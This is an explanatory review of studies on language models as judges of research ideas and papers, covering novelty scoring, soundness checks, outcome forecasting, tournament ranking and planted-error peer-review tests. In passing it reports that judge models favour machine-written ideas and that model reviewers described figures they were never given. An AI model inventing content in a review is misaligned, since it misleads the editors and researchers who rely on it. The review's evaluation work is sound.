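The benchmark is limited because one model condensed the reviewers' comments into the reference reasons and another graded the match. Its measures also don't test whether models rank ideas correctly, which a shortlist requires. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* tests this on 20 ideas, using the same five-point rubric and a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The model's scores for how far an idea differed from the papers that inspired it had a correlation of 0.68 with the average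 of three PhD students' scores. The correlation was 0.50 for scores of how new the idea was compared with papers from a wider web search. With so few ideas, the 95% intervals are wide (roughly 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.8), so the difference may be chance.

*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reports a less favourable result for research questions, which reviewers can judge without assessing a method. In each of 50 cases, two experts and two models compared a published paper's question with the best of five that GPT-5.5 wrote from the same background papers. They judged which was less obvious, without knowing the source of either. One expert preferred the published question in 78% of cases and the other in 56%. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred GPT-5.5's question in 82%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 52%, with many ties.

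The table gives the agreement that Sinhahajari and colleagues report, along with the kappa that follows from their figures.

| Who is compared | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two experts | 60% | 0.21 |
| The two models | 52% | 0.09 |
| One expert and one model (four pairs) | 22% to 40% | 0.03 to 0.06 |

The experts agreed on 60% of cases largely because both usually chose the published question. Kappa corrects for that shared preference, and by that measure they agreed only slightly on which cases were exceptions. The study is therefore good evidence that the models tended to prefer machine-written questions and the experts tended to prefer published ones, but weak evidence about how well anyone can judge an individual question. It also covers only two experts, and comparing the best of five machine questions with a single published one gives the machine side an advantage.

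The experts found many of GPT-5.5's questions narrow and tied to one background paper, although the questions used the language of research gaps. The models seem to have missed this, but Gemini detected it when Sinhahajari and colleagues asked about it directly. On a scale from 0 to 3, where higher means more tied to one source, Gemini gave GPT-5.5's questions 1.35 and the published ones 0.47. Embeddings did not reveal the problem, because the published questions were closer in meaning to the background papers than GPT-5.5's were. Distance from earlier papers is therefore a poor substitute for a novelty judgment.

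### Which setup choices change the verdict

A model's verdict also depends on how someone asks for it. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested six models from the GPT-5 and Claude families, changing one part of the setup at a time. They took novel ideas from highly rated ICLR 2026 papers whose reviewers praised the originality and never disputed it. They compared these with ideas from poorly rated papers whose reviewers disputed the originality, and with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated in a single pass without access to the literature.

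The researchers assumed that the generated ideas were less novel than the best human ones. To check this, a computer science professor spent about five hours comparing 30 pairs of ideas without knowing which were human. The strongest judge had got 25 of these pairs wrong. The professor chose the human idea in all 30.

The table gives macro-F1 for pointwise scoring of the best human ideas and the generated ones. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 100 and weights recognising novel ideas and recognising the rest equally.

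| Change to the setup | Effect on macro-F1, from worst-affected to best-affected model |
|---|---|
| Remove the warning against trivial contributions | −8.2 to +12.7 |
| Remove the definition of novelty altogether | −5.9 to +8.9 |
| Rewrite each idea as a purpose and a mechanism | −8.2 to +1.6 |
| Use low reasoning effort instead of high | −3.4 to +6.1 |
| Supply five related abstracts | −2.0 to +5.2 |
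| Ask once instead of taking a majority of three | −2.7 to +2.0 |

The wording of the prompt and the format of the idea mattered most. No change to the wording helped every model, and a prompt that improves one model can harm another, so anyone who switches models has to test the prompt again.

Paired comparisons were far less stable. With one prompt, the model learned that reviewers at a leading conference had found one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and had to identify which was which. With another, it had to pick the novel idea with no mention of reviewers. On pairs that included a generated idea, removing the mention of reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points and changed its verdict on 55.8% of pairs. Some of these changes may be ties, which counted as wrong. The finding doesn't depend on the assumption about generated ideas, because two different verdicts on the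 same pair can't both be right.

Testing on human papers would not have revealed the problem, because GPT-5.4 looked like the steadier judge until machine ideas were involved. On pairs of human ideas, it lost only about 7 points from the same change, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost 21.

Some setups still performed well. With pointwise scoring, Claude Opus 4.6 stayed between 85 and 93 on the human and generated ideas through every change in the table. This is a good result for separating excellent human ideas from weak machine-generated ones, but the 200 ideas on an owner's list would probably be much closer in quality.

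Retrieval helped less than you might expect from the procedure above. It raised accuracy by at most 16 points, and only for some models. Sternlicht and colleagues also tried a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with unlimited web search. It scored 78, 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with the standard setup, and cost ten times as much. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* found a similarly small effect. Its judges' scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.36 to 0.38 when the judges worked from memory, and at 0.39 when the judges saw up to ten related papers.

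These results don't necessarily conflict with those from Co-Scientist, where search sharply lowered the novelty scores of already published ideas, because the two tests measured different things. One paper is enough to show that an idea is already in print, and search can find that paper. Sternlicht and colleagues asked how original an idea was, and for most such ideas no single earlier paper gives the answer. The retrieved papers could even mislead the model. In one case, it had correctly judged a combination of two concepts to be novel, then dismissed it after seeing a separate paper on each. In another, it had recognised an idea as a mix of known parts, then called it novel because the supplied papers didn't contain it.

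The same distinction matters for the Idea Novelty Checker. Sternlicht and colleagues also tested it, along with a newer version of the AI Scientist's checker, and their cheapest simple prompt beat both by 8 to 29 points at as little as 1/32 of the cost. That is a strong reason not to use the Idea Novelty Checker to grade originality. It is weaker evidence about whether the tool's search can find an earlier paper that contains the idea, which is what Shahid and colleagues designed it to do.

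### Why one recent study found better agreement

The most encouraging result comes from *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that GPT-6 Astra agrees with experts about as well as they agree with one another. Three experts scored 72 ideas from six idea-generating systems without knowing which system produced each one. Their scores correlated with each other at 0.57 on average. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.59, and those of the weakest judge, Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.43.

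Whether that is right depends on how the 0.59 was calculated, which the paper doesn't state. If it compares GPT-6 Astra with the experts one at a time, the model did as well as another expert would. If it compares the model with the average score of all three experts, the model did worse, since we would expect another expert to reach 0.67.

The figures are also averages over six measures, only two of which concern novelty. One measures whether the idea offers an inspiring new perspective, which the judge decides without looking at any literature. The other compares the idea with retrieved papers. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra kept up with the experts on every measure except soundness, so strong scores on the other measures are not offsetting weak ones on novelty.

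Stronger judges partly explain why agreement with experts was so much higher in InsightPro than in the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues. Within InsightPro, agreement rose with the strength of the model. *SCI-IDEA* used the older GPT-4.1, whose scores correlated at only 0.02 to 0.17 with those of 15 experts and were 3 to 4 points higher on a ten-point scale. But newer models aren't reliably better at this task. In the pointwise test by Sternlicht and colleagues, GPT-5.1 beat both GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 on the human and generated ideas with the standard prompt.

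Sample size explains less of the difference between the results. For a single measure on 72 ideas, a correlation of 0.59 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 0.72, which is too wide to show that the model equals an expert but rules out the near-zero agreement in *SCI-IDEA*. The rubrics also differ, since one measures whether a question is non-obvious and the other whether an idea is inspiring.

The most likely main reason is who wrote the ideas. GPT-6 Astra generated all 72 ideas in the InsightPro test, so the experts and the judge were comparing machine ideas with each other, whereas Sinhahajari and colleagues compared machine questions with human ones. Suppose experts score four machine ideas 3, 4, 5 and 6, and four human ideas 5, 6, 7 and 8. A model gives the human ideas the same scores as the experts but adds four points to each machine idea, scoring them 7, 8, 9 and 10. Its correlation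 with the experts on the machine ideas is 1, yet it rates the machine ideas two points above the human ones on average, while the experts rate them two points below.

A judge could therefore rank machine ideas about as well as an expert and still overrate all of them relative to human work. Self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own output, could have raised all 72 scores without lowering the correlation. This explanation fits both studies, but neither tested it. In a direct test, GPT-6 Astra or an equally strong model would score human and machine ideas together on novelty alone, and several experts would score the same ideas blind.

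### Using a novelty check

The part of a novelty check most worth the effort is the search for an earlier paper that already contains the idea. The prompt that Liu and colleagues give their idea generator is a good model. The generator must run at least three differently worded searches and read the most relevant sources. It must then report the closest earlier work, the overlap, what remains new and any risk of duplication that the search has not ruled out. The searches should cover the mechanism and the problem separately, and at least one should use the vocabulary of a neighbouring field. Abstracts are enough for sorting, but the closest few papers need to be read in full because their abstracts may omit the overlapping method.

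The owner of a system can test how well its search finds existing work without recruiting experts. They can have a model rewrite each of 50 published papers as a proposal in different words, then count how often the search puts the original paper in its top ten. If it succeeds for 35 of the 50, it finds about 70% of such papers, with a 95% interval of roughly 56% to 81%. The system should report this rate with every "novel" verdict. The rate is probably too high for generated ideas, because each test proposal comes from a single paper, while a generated idea may draw on several.

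The reviewer should answer narrow questions, such as "Which paper comes closest to this claim, and what does the idea add?", because a person can check the answer. Asking "How novel is this idea?" produces a number that may depend on the wording of the prompt. The reviewer should also be asked whether the idea is only a small variation on one paper, since Gemini noticed that problem when asked about it but overlooked it when judging how obvious a question was. Each claim should have at least three possible verdicts: an earlier paper contains it, an earlier paper contains part of it, or the search found no match.

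All the ideas should use the same template and be about the same length. Liu and colleagues scored ideas as short cards and again as longer plans, with the core idea unchanged. For their best system, the longer versions gained 2.7 points out of 100 for novelty relative to the literature, averaged over two judges. As short cards, that system's ideas had led the strongest rival's by only 1.7 points. The extra detail may have made real differences from earlier work easier to see, and some further searching went into the plans, but a system could gain as much by writing more.

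If a score is still needed, the owner should get it with two or three reasonable wordings of the prompt and test each wording on both machine and human ideas. When the verdict changes with the wording, an expert should decide. Sternlicht and colleagues found that when a judge compared two models' ideas, changing only the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 points. Readers should believe a claim that one generator's ideas are more novel than another's only if it holds across such changes.

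A model's novelty score should not be used to choose between human and machine ideas, because the models in the study by Sinhahajari and colleagues tended to favor the opposite group from the experts. It should not be used to pick the final ten ideas from 200 either, since the highest scores may go to old ideas whose sources the search missed. It should never be used to announce a discovery. A verdict of "not new" that cites a paper is much safer to act on, because a person can open the paper and check whether the idea is there.

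## Judging whether an idea is sound and promising

A new idea may still rest on a badly designed experiment, need data that nobody can get, or not work. A single "quality" score combines predictions about all three problems, and a reviewer can be good at predicting one and poor at predicting another.

### Three forecasts in one score

Soundness depends on the plan. A plan for the two-language idea that only counted disagreements between English and Japanese answers would be unsound, because it wouldn't identify which answers were false. Feasibility depends on resources, which here include questions with verified answers in both languages and someone who reads Japanese. Promise depends on facts about the world, in this case whether chatbots' false answers really differ between languages.

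The three also call for different responses. An owner can fix an unsound plan by rewriting it, and can often make an infeasible one feasible with more money or time, but neither rewriting nor extra resources will make a false hypothesis true.

Averaging a reviewer's estimates can favor the idea that is less likely to succeed. Suppose a reviewer gives idea A a 90% chance of being sound, a 90% chance of being feasible if sound, and a 10% chance of a useful result if both hold. Idea B gets 50%, 60% and 50%. A has the higher average, 63% against 53%. An idea has to pass all three tests, so the chances multiply, and B is nearly twice as likely to succeed (15% against 8%).

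Each forecast therefore needs its own question, worded so that someone can check the answer:

- For soundness, the reviewer should name the result that would count against the claim and say whether the plan could produce it.
- For feasibility, it should list the data, equipment, people and hours required.
- For promise, it should give the probability of a stated outcome, such as catching 30% of false answers while flagging under 5% of true ones.

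Agreement on overall quality can hide a weakness on one of these qualities. *IdeaScientist* (2026) had two experts score 50 proposals from nine systems. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.56, and the three best model judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. The paper calls the models a reasonable proxy for experts, but they probably did slightly worse than another expert would have, because the formula given earlier puts another expert's correlation with that average at about 0.63. The models may fall short on soundness, since Liu and colleagues found it the hardest quality for experts and models to agree on.

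Asking about each criterion separately matters less when comparing whole idea-generating systems. In *Ideation Arena*, experts' ratings of systems on different criteria correlated above 0.95. But those ratings pool many ideas per system, and an owner choosing among 200 ideas from one system needs to know how those ideas differ from each other.

### How models' ratings differ from scientists'

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, asked researchers to rate model-written hypotheses about their own work. The team began with 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A model extracted each paper's central puzzle and background facts, and the team discarded extracts that came too close to the papers' own hypotheses. Twenty-six models then proposed hypotheses from the remaining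 extracts.

After passing a test on what the ratings meant, each author rated five clearly different hypotheses from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. Feasibility meant whether someone could design a concrete experiment to test the hypothesis, so it overlapped with soundness and did not account for money or equipment. The team invited 112,101 scientists, of whom 6,749 took part and 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

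The team then gave the same rubric to three models from 2025: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, which searches the web. No model's scores correlated with the scientists' scores above 0.35 on any dimension. The models' scores clustered in the upper middle of the scale, so a pass mark of 5 would let nearly every idea through. The scientists used the extremes and rated weak ideas harshly. Explicitly encouraging the models to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation by only 0.33 points.

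The models came closest to the scientists in judging how likely a hypothesis is to be true. A likely reason is that a model can compare a hypothesis with the science it has read, whereas judging feasibility depends more on practical experience that papers leave out. Bao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The 0.35 figure somewhat understates the models' performance, because some scientists rate more harshly than others and a model has no information about how harsh a particular rater is. Comparing two hypotheses rated by the same scientist removes that problem. When the models had to pick the better one, they matched the scientist on 60–61% of pairs for probability, 56–59% for feasibility and 53–61% for novelty. Guessing would give 50%, so the models are still weak at this. Only one scientist rated each hypothesis, so how much better anyone could do is unknown.

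The "no" in the study's title also refers to null hypotheses, which predict that an expected effect is absent. Human authors proposed one in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. A reviewer can't correct this through better selection, because it can only choose among the ideas that were generated.

The scientists' preferences are also an imperfect measure of merit. A one-point rise in rated probability was associated with a 0.31-point rise in willingness to pursue a hypothesis, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Senior scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses even though they rated them no lower. All the scientists knew that the hypotheses came from AI, which may have affected the ratings.

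Bao and colleagues found that training on the ratings helped a small open model, Qwen3-14B, predict which hypothesis a scientist would prefer. In biology, it was right on 69% of new pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. They point out that these rates beat the 61% agreement between independent reviewers, but that figure comes from conference reviewers judging finished papers, so the comparison is loose. A version trained only on feasibility picked the more probable hypothesis just 50–57% of the time, which supports asking about each criterion separately.

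### Approving flawed plans

Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested soundness by itself in *SoundnessBench*. They started with 35,209 ICLR submissions and kept papers whose reviewers were confident and closely agreed on a soundness score. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted each paper's hypothesis and experiment plan, without the results, to produce 1,099 proposals, 641 with high soundness scores and 458 with low ones. Twelve models then classified each proposal as sound or flawed.

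With a standard prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals on average, but also 74.0% of the flawed ones. With a strict prompt to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved 36.2% of the sound proposals and 19.9% of the flawed ones.

Suppose 120 of the 200 ideas are sound and 80 are flawed. The table applies the measured rates to these numbers.

| Reviewer and prompt | Sound ideas approved | Flawed ideas approved | Flawed share of approvals |
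|---|---|---|---|
| Average model, standard | 110 | 59 | 35% |
| Average model, strict | 43 | 16 | 27% |
| GPT-5.4, standard | 90 | 28 | 24% |
| GPT-5.4, strict | 0 | 0 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard | 117 | 57 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, strict | 80 | 22 | 22% |

With the standard prompt, the average model barely reduces the share of flawed ideas in the pool from the original 40%. The strict prompt works better for someone who needs only ten ideas and can accept losing many sound ones, as long as the best aren't among them. That prompt helped Claude Opus 4.6 but made GPT-5.4 reject every proposal, so anyone using it has to test it on the model that will do the reviewing.

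The optimism that Ho and colleagues describe is only part of the problem. The strict prompt made the typical model less likely to approve proposals, but no better at telling sound ones from flawed ones. The average of the two success rates (sound proposals approved and flawed ones rejected) was 58.9% with the standard prompt and 58.2% with the strict one, where guessing would give 50%.

The ICLR reviewers had seen the results, which may have shaped their soundness scores. Ho and colleagues therefore had 12 machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plan alone, with one researcher per proposal. The models with the standard prompt approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers labeled flawed, almost the same as the 65.3% they approved of those flawed by the ICLR labels among the same 327.

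The published rates imply that the two sets of labels agreed on 260 of the 327 proposals, a kappa of about 0.53, and that the researchers judged that 50 of the 119 proposals with high ICLR scores were flawed. Some of the strict prompt's rejections may therefore have been fair, but even by the researchers' labels, the prompt approved only about a third of the sound proposals.

The models do detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues planted a severe mismatch between hypothesis and experiment in 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. Subtler flaws get through, even when the reviewer can search the literature. A reviewing tool with search still approved 65.7% of flawed proposals at its most balanced setting. Memory of the papers doesn't explain the results, because the models did about as badly on papers published after their training data ended.

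The test is a limited guide to reviewing machine-generated ideas. Its proposals came from finished human papers, whose authors had already discarded plans that failed early, and machine ideas may have different flaws. The study also did not measure how well a second expert would have done. Its newest models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, are older than GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

### Checking forecasts against experiments

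Unlike a soundness score, which is still an opinion, a forecast of which idea will work better can be right or wrong. Wen, Si and colleagues (*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, 2025) built a test of such forecasts from conference papers that compared methods on at least three benchmarks. The forecaster reads two ideas without their results and picks the one that won on more benchmarks. At least one idea in each of the 1,585 test pairs appeared after the model's training data ended.

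Wen and colleagues asked the model about each pair of ideas twice, swapping the order, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. Under this rule, random guessing would score 25% if the model guessed afresh each time and 50% if it kept its first choice. GPT-4.1 with a literature search scored 51.9%, which they describe as no better than random guessing. That description is accurate only if the model rarely changed its answer when the order was swapped. If it changed often, it was right more often than not on the pairs it answered consistently.

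Training on 6,000 earlier pairs raised GPT-4.1's score to 77.0%. Papers usually report that their own new method beats older ones, so a model might score well just by picking the newer idea. But Wen and colleagues found that accuracy hardly depended on whether the newer idea had won.

They also compared the system with 25 experts on 45 pairs of ideas about language processing. The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 pairs, no better than chance, and the system was right on 29, or 64.4%. With so few pairs, the 95% interval for the system's accuracy is roughly 50% to 77%. On 33 unpublished ideas from the execution study by Si and colleagues, the system was 63.6% accurate at predicting whether an idea would beat its baseline, with an interval of about 47% to 78%. The paper doesn't report how often the baseline won, so always predicting the same outcome might have done as well.

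In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) repeated the exercise with public leaderboards and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They trained it on language-processing results and used the same two-order rule.

| Test pairs | Model without this training | Qwen3-8B after training |
|---|---|---|
| Language processing (869 pairs) | GPT-5, 61.1% | 77.1% |
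| Other fields, such as speech and molecules (705 pairs) | GPT-5, 46.0% | 45.7% |
| Pairs collected by Wen and colleagues (1,750 pairs) | GPT-4.1 with search, 51.4% | 63.4% |

The small model's advantage over GPT-5 disappeared outside the field it was trained on. The test set from outside that field was probably also harder, because it included ideas with nearly equal results. The result is still a reason not to assume that a forecaster trained in one field will work in another. In a field with thousands of recorded results, training on them may help more than using a stronger general model.

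A correct forecast can also come with a worthless explanation. Mule and colleagues trained a model to give reasons, and one version sometimes preferred an idea for being "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. In the study by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4.1 stayed at about 48% after training on its own written reasoning but reached 77.0% when trained on outcomes alone.

Laboratory experiments are harder to forecast. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Fifteen models answered 14% to 26% correctly, and human experts about 20%. A forecaster that is usually wrong can still help choose experiments if its confidence shows which forecasts to trust. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they thought nobody could answer without running the experiment to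 about 80% on those they thought predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the outcome, so their ratings didn't show which forecasts to trust.

More recent models with better tools do beat chance. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models up to eight hours, a graphics processor and web access to rank experiments by their outcomes. One task was to rank 13 versions of a chemical reaction by how much product each gave. On 100 tasks from recent papers, the best setup's rankings had an average correlation of 0.478 with the measured order, and the worst setup's had 0.227. If the values follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.478 means putting about two-thirds of pairs in the right order. On 16 further tasks from unpublished experiments, 12 of the 13 setups did significantly better than random.

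Those scores may understate what the models can do on ordinary experiments, because Tu and colleagues left out simple trends and chose many of the public tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's results in trial runs. But GPT-6 Astra's score didn't rise at its highest effort setting, where it typically ran nearly five times as long as at medium. In unsuccessful runs, the models often calculated something convenient that didn't control the outcome. The setups' rankings also agreed with each other more than with the measurements (0.52 against 0.33), so a second model's agreement may only mean that it made the same assumption.

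### Ranking ideas by tournament

When a model's scores bunch together, paired comparison forces it to choose. In Bao and colleagues' data, o4-mini Deep Research matched the scientist's feasibility judgments on 41% of pairs when its choices were derived from separate ratings, and on 59% when it compared the two hypotheses directly. Much of the gain comes from removing ties, which counted as wrong. A judge that gives both hypotheses equal ratings in 30% of pairs and guesses on the rest would score 35%. The order and wording effects described earlier can still influence direct comparisons.

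A tournament turns many such choices into a ranking. The Bradley–Terry model described earlier fits all the results at once, while Elo updates the ratings after each match. If idea A has rating R_A and meets idea B, its expected score is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

and its new rating is

R_A + K × (S − E_A),

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one match can move a rating. Suppose K is 32 and the two-language idea, rated 1200, meets an idea rated 1300. Its expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.25), or 0.36. If it wins, it gains 32 × 0.64, or 20.5 points, and rises to 1220.5, while its opponent falls to 1279.5. If the favourite wins, only 11.5 points change hands.

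Elo ratings depend partly on the order of the matches, so an owner with a fixed list of 200 ideas should collect all the results and then fit a Bradley–Terry model. Elo suits a system like Co-Scientist, where new hypotheses keep arriving. Co-Scientist compares top-ranked hypotheses through a simulated debate of several turns and lower-ranked ones through a single quick comparison. It tends to match similar hypotheses and gives more matches to new and top-ranked ones. Its developers found that answers with higher Elo ratings were more often correct on a set of difficult science questions. That is a useful check, but it used questions with known answers rather than untried hypotheses.

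Zhang and colleagues' large test on conference papers found both gains and side effects. The papers their tournament chose averaged 20.0 citations, compared with 19.4 for those the human reviewers accepted, even though acceptance brings publicity that can raise citations.

The tournament accepted only 41.0% of the papers that the human reviewers had accepted. The conference accepted 31% of submissions, so random selection at the same rate would have produced a 31% overlap. Zhang and colleagues call the tournament's overlap roughly on par with that between two human committees at NeurIPS, but the published counts give a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.14, compared with about 0.34 for the NeurIPS committees.

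The tournament accepted 12% of learning theory papers, compared with 50% for human reviewers, and 56% of robotics papers, compared with 32%. Its top papers were closer in topic to other submissions than the human reviewers' top papers were, and the difference was statistically significant at three of five conferences. Its choices were also concentrated in fewer institutions. At the 2024 conference, ten institutions produced 37.2% of its top papers, compared with 26.7% of the human reviewers' top papers. The cause of this concentration is unclear, since well-known institutions may work more often on topics the model ranks highly.

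Zhang and colleagues corrected the imbalance between fields by making the tournament accept the same share of papers from each field as the human reviewers had. Average citations fell only from 20.0 to 19.0. An owner who wants a varied shortlist can similarly run a separate tournament for each topic. However, the tournament compared finished papers with results, so the citation gains may not carry over to untried ideas.

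### What a tournament cannot repair

More matches make a ranking more stable, but they only measure the judge's preferences more precisely. In a case study, Jiang found one such preference in a model judge, which gave high scores to ambitious, broadly stated ideas that rarely matched later research and could treat technically grounded ideas as merely incremental.

Human judges also tended to favor length slightly in *Ideation Arena*, where experts preferred the longer proposal in 53% to 59% of comparisons between systems with similar ratings. Adjusting for length changed the ranking noticeably, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.88 between the original and adjusted rankings. This is another reason to keep all proposals about the same length.

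Elo ratings are only relative, since every point one idea gains is a point another loses. The top-rated idea in a weak group may have a rating of 1500 and still not be worth trying.

The owner can reduce this problem by checking each idea for soundness and feasibility before the tournament, then asking the judge only which idea is more likely to produce the stated result. The owner can also add past ideas with known results as a fixed point of comparison, such as five that worked and five that failed, all from the same field and rewritten in the same template. These should be unpublished, so that the judge hasn't already seen their results. A judge with no skill would have only a 1 in 252 chance of ranking all five successes above all five failures. If the successes and failures are mixed together, the owner has little reason to trust the rest of the ranking. If the judge separates them and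 only three new ideas rank above the failures, the owner should consider trying three ideas instead of ten.

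## Finding errors in finished results

Once someone has tried an idea, the reviewer has a paper, a program or a proof to examine. A tester can then put a known mistake into the work and see whether the reviewer finds it.

### The planted-error test

The tester plants errors in a real paper. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) used an astrophysics paper that reported a 200-fold speedup, from about 13 hours to 4 minutes, and changed the 4 to a 6. Thirteen hours divided by 200 is 3.9 minutes, so the altered sentence contradicts itself. The tester then asks for an ordinary review, without hinting that anything is wrong, and counts how many of the planted errors the reviewer points out. The tester also requests a review of the unaltered paper and counts the false complaints.

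An evaluation of a reviewer should count both the flawed papers it catches and the sound papers it wrongly objects to. Suppose 20 of 100 papers contain a serious error, and a reviewer objects to 60% of those 20. If it also objects to half of the 80 sound papers, it raises 12 justified objections and 40 unjustified ones. If it objects to only 5% of the sound papers, it raises 12 justified objections and 4 unjustified ones. Its sensitivity to serious errors is 60% in both cases, but an editor could act on the objections only in the second case.

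Counting false alarms takes more work than counting detections because the untouched paper may also have errors, so someone has to decide whether each complaint about it is right. Many tests therefore report only detections. The survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes an early example in which Liu and Shah planted one error in each of 13 computer science papers and models found seven of the errors.

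### Harsh reviews that miss the flaw

Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles published that year in 20 leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection, with rates ranging from 17.5% to 100% across models. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw, suited to the field, in each article. Individual models detected from 17.0% to 60.5% of these flaws.

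A recommendation of major revision isn't necessarily a false alarm, since published articles can have real weaknesses and good journals often require large changes before accepting a paper. The differences between the models are more informative. If a model recommends major revision for every article, its verdicts don't help separate strong articles from weak ones, however reasonable each review sounds. The detection rates are easier to interpret, and even the best model missed about 40% of the flaws.

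More direct evidence of false alarms comes from weaker models. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested three openly available models on whether published articles contained "clear errors". The models flagged most of the articles, and Gemma 3 27B flagged almost all of them. A check of 30 articles found only two plausible cases, both too complex to be sure about.

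Other tests found models too generous. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), model reviewers missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not been given. A review's harshness or generosity is therefore weak evidence of how closely the model read the paper.

A better test is to compare a system's reviews of a sound paper and a flawed version of it. A reviewer that lists the same weaknesses for both hasn't detected the flaw, even if its list looks perceptive. Dycke and Gurevych (2026) made matched versions of papers with and without flaws in the research logic, such as a conclusion that the results don't support, and found that the flaws had no significant effect on the reviews that automatic systems wrote.

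### Which errors reviewers catch

Zubeldia and colleagues measured detections and false alarms on 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers, all posted after the tested models' training data ended. They planted four types of error:

- Citation errors misreport what another paper found.
- Numerical errors break the paper's arithmetic.
- Mathematical errors corrupt an equation.
- General errors range from a typo to an abstract that contradicts the rest of the paper.

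Each type of error came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. Each paper had one unaltered copy and three altered copies, which usually contained four errors each. There were 357 errors in total.

The short prompt in the table is a single sentence asking for a referee report, and the detailed prompt has 978 lines. Claude Code is a version of Claude Opus 4.7 that can run programs and download papers. Skepthical is the researchers' own system, which uses separate agents to check citations, mathematics and numbers.

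| Share of planted errors found | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, detailed | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Skepthical | – | 70.6% | – | 76.7% |

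With the short prompt, the choice of model changed the detection rate by about 50 percentage points. Detailed instructions helped the weaker models most. A concise version of the 978-line instructions was enough to bring GPT-5.5 to 68.9% on astrophysics and 76.1% on machine learning, within two points of Skepthical on both. So one strong model with good instructions can find about as many errors as a much more elaborate system.

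Reviewers don't always use the tools they have. With the detailed prompt, Claude Code wrote Python scripts to check the astrophysics papers and caught 91.1% of their numerical errors, compared with 79.1% for the same model without tools. With the short prompt, it had the same tools but wrote no scripts. It could also have downloaded cited papers but never did. Skepthical, which has to download and read them, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. An owner who wants a particular check should therefore make it compulsory. On machine-learning papers, compulsory reading made no significant difference, probably because the models already knew that literature well.

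The overall rates also give small mistakes as much weight as serious ones. On the machine-learning papers, the capable reviewers caught 71% of the "subtle" general errors, which were typos and similar slips. They caught only 45% of the "clear" general errors, which matter far more to someone deciding whether to believe a result. These included methods that didn't match the results and claims of evidence that the paper never presented.

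For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints about untouched papers were clearly false. This share can rise even when a reviewer makes fewer false complaints, because it also depends on the total number of complaints. On machine-learning papers, the detailed prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false complaints from 12 to 9, but it also reduced total complaints from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%. A report on a reviewer should therefore also give the number of false complaints per paper.

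Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger systems, 30% of these complaints were false on astrophysics papers and 67% on machine-learning papers, compared with 3% of general complaints. These figures are somewhat uncertain because Skepthical's own mathematics module did the checking. Any mistakes it made would count against the reviewers, and it might be biased toward Skepthical's own complaints.

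### Checking the grader

Deciding whether a review found a planted error also takes judgment, and this study required 4,084 such decisions. A panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, made the decisions by majority vote, with a further check of doubtful cases. To test the panel, one of the researchers graded every review of one randomly chosen astrophysics paper, without seeing the panel's verdicts or knowing which system had written each review.

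The researcher and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions (96.2%), with a kappa of 0.91. In all five disagreements, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the errors don't cancel out. The researcher rejected five of the panel's 46 detections, or about one in nine. If the same share were rejected across all the astrophysics papers, Skepthical's 70.6% would fall to about 63%. The ranking of systems would change less, unless the panel over-credited some systems more than others.

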